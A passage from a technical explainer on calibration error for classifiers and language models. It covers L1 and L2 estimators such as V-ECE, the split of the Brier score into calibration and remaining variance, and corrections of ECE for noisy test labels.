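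*A Consistent and Differentiable Lₚ Canonical Calibration Error Estimator* (Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko, 2022) presents an earlier method that can estimate either the L1 or the L2 error. It estimates the accuracy at each confidence from a weighted average of labels, giving more weight to answers with similar confidences. But like binning, it measures the distance between the confidence and an estimated accuracy, so noise in the estimate can look like miscalibration.

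Berta and colleagues' V-ECE avoids this upward bias by splitting the test set into two parts. On one part, it fits a curve that predicts accuracy from confidence. For each answer in the other part, it records Z − q if the curve is above the stated confidence q, and q − Z if it is below. The average of these values estimates the L1 error. The parts then swap roles so that every answer contributes.

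The curve only has to show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each confidence level. If it is right at every level, the expected result equals the true L1 error. A mistake subtracts a gap that should have been added, so it can only lower the expected result. In the three-bin example, getting the lowest bin wrong would reduce the estimate from 0.175 to 0.075. Mistakes are most likely where the gap is small, and these mistakes have little effect on the result.

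Berta and colleagues tested the method on the predictions of 176 real two-class classifiers. They generated new labels from a known accuracy curve, so they knew the true calibration error. Most methods that fitted their bins or curve to the same data they scored overestimated the L1 error in 69–98% of tests. The versions of V-ECE overestimated it in 13–34%.

This did not make V-ECE clearly more accurate than ordinary ECE. With 15 equally filled bins, ECE had similar errors in estimating the L1 calibration error. Methods that used the same data for fitting and scoring were also better at ranking models by L1 error. V-ECE did beat the debiased estimator for the L2 error, even though its median estimate was 37% of the true value, compared with 84% for L1.

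These classifiers are a limited guide to language models because they used tabular data and were mostly well calibrated, with a median L1 error of 0.012. Many of the language models discussed earlier had ECEs above 0.1, and noise makes up a smaller share of a measured error that large.

### Reasons to report each error

L1 error is easier to interpret, because an error of 0.1 means that stated confidence differs from the accuracy at that confidence by 10 percentage points on average. It also limits the error in a forecast of the number of right answers. If the L1 error on 1,000 answers is 0.1 and a user selects some of them by their confidence, the sum of the selected answers' confidences differs from the expected number of right answers among them by at most 100.

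The L1 error also limits the extra penalty from acting on the stated confidence. With the earlier penalties of 9 for accepting a wrong answer and 1 for rejecting a right one, the threshold for accepting is 0.9. If the model assigns 95% confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time, accepting them has an expected penalty of 1.8, compared with 0.8 for rejecting them. Relying on the stated confidence therefore adds 1 to the expected penalty. This increase cannot exceed the sum of the two penalties times the gap between confidence and accuracy, here 10 × 0.15 = 1.5. Averaged over all answers, it is at most 10 times the L1 error.

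The square root of the L2 error is never smaller than the L1 error, so it also gives a valid limit, though a looser one. For the model with a gap of 0.5 on a fifth of its answers, the L1 limit is 1 per answer and the L2 limit is about 2.2.

L2 is more useful than L1 for detecting large errors that affect only some answers. In the comparison at the start of this section, L2 was five times as high for the model with the concentrated errors, while L1 was the same for both models. An evaluator can also correct L2 for sampling noise with a simple formula. L2 is one of the two parts of the Brier score, so it helps explain why a model's Brier score is high or low.

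### Splitting the Brier score

The expected Brier score is the sum of two averages over the model's answers:

mean of (q − Z)² = mean of (q − A(q))² + mean of A(q)(1 − A(q))

The first term on the right is the L2 calibration error. The second is the variance that remains in the outcomes once we know the stated confidence. This variance is low when the confidence separates answers that are nearly always right from answers that are nearly always wrong, and high when the confidence is uninformative.

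If every answer in the three-bin example has its bin's mean confidence, the Brier score is 0.031 + 0.180 = 0.211. A model that always stated its average accuracy, 0.75, would have no calibration error and a second term of 0.1875, so its Brier score would be lower, at 0.1875. The original confidences score worse because their miscalibration outweighs the little information they provide. Recalibrating the original confidences would lower their score to 0.180.

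ECE measures only calibration, so it can favour a model that always states its average accuracy. In the earlier example, the model answered 50 easy questions correctly 90% of the time and 50 hard ones correctly 50% of the time, so it would have an ECE of zero if it stated 70% confidence on every question.

| Stated confidence | ECE | L2 calibration error | Remaining chance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
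| 0.7 on every question | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 on easy questions, 0.55 on hard ones | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.17 | 0.1725 |

Users can tell from the second model's confidence which answers to check, yet its ECE is worse than the first model's. ECE also failed to reveal a similar weakness in the experiments of Finlay and colleagues, where a method that barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones nearly matched CALIBER's ECE. Reporting the Brier score or AUROC alongside ECE reveals this weakness.

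Every proper loss splits into a calibration error and a remaining term. Log loss, for example, has its own calibration error. Berta and colleagues prove that no single proper loss has the L1 error as its calibration term. V-ECE avoids this limitation by using a different proper loss for each stated confidence.

### Wrong labels in the test set

The discussion so far assumes correct test labels. If a checker makes mistakes, the confidences in each bin stay the same, but the measured accuracy becomes the pass rate, which depends on the false-pass rate α and the false-fail rate β as it does in training. If the checker flips 20% of labels in each direction, a perfectly calibrated model appears overconfident by 16 percentage points on answers given 90% confidence. Wrong labels can also hide miscalibration. If a lenient judge passes 20% of wrong answers and fails no correct ones, a bin with 80%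 accuracy has a pass rate of 84%. A model that states 84% confidence on those answers appears calibrated but is overconfident by 4 percentage points.

Penso's noise-corrected ECE inverts the pass-rate formula to estimate the true accuracy of each bin before calculating the gap. In the notation used here, the corrected gap is

|(r − α)/(1 − α − β) − C|

where r is the bin's measured pass rate and C is its mean confidence. The evaluator also limits the corrected accuracy to between 0 and 1. This requires only the average effect of the errors in each bin, so the evaluator does not need to find out which labels are wrong.

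Penso used the corrected measure to fit the temperature of medical image classifiers when 20% of the labels in the calibration data were wrong. On a set of chest X-rays, ordinary temperature scaling with these noisy labels raised the adaptive ECE on clean test labels from 0.02–0.05 to about 0.12. The corrected version lowered it to about 0.015, as low as fitting with clean labels did.

The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are known and the same in every bin. If the judge is more likely to pass wrong answers that sound confident, using its average false-pass rate will leave the estimated accuracy of the high-confidence bins too high and hide some of the model's overconfidence. The evaluator can avoid this by estimating separate rates for those bins.

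Correcting for label errors also increases the effect of sampling noise. For a calibrated bin of n = 50 answers at 90% confidence, the average absolute gap is about 0.03 with correct labels. With 20% of labels flipped in each direction (α = β = 0.2), it is about 0.08 after the correction, because dividing by 1 − α − β = 0.6 magnifies the random error in the pass rate r. For the L2 error, the evaluator can correct for this noise by subtracting r(1 − r)/((n − 1)(1 − α − β)²) from each bin's squared gap.
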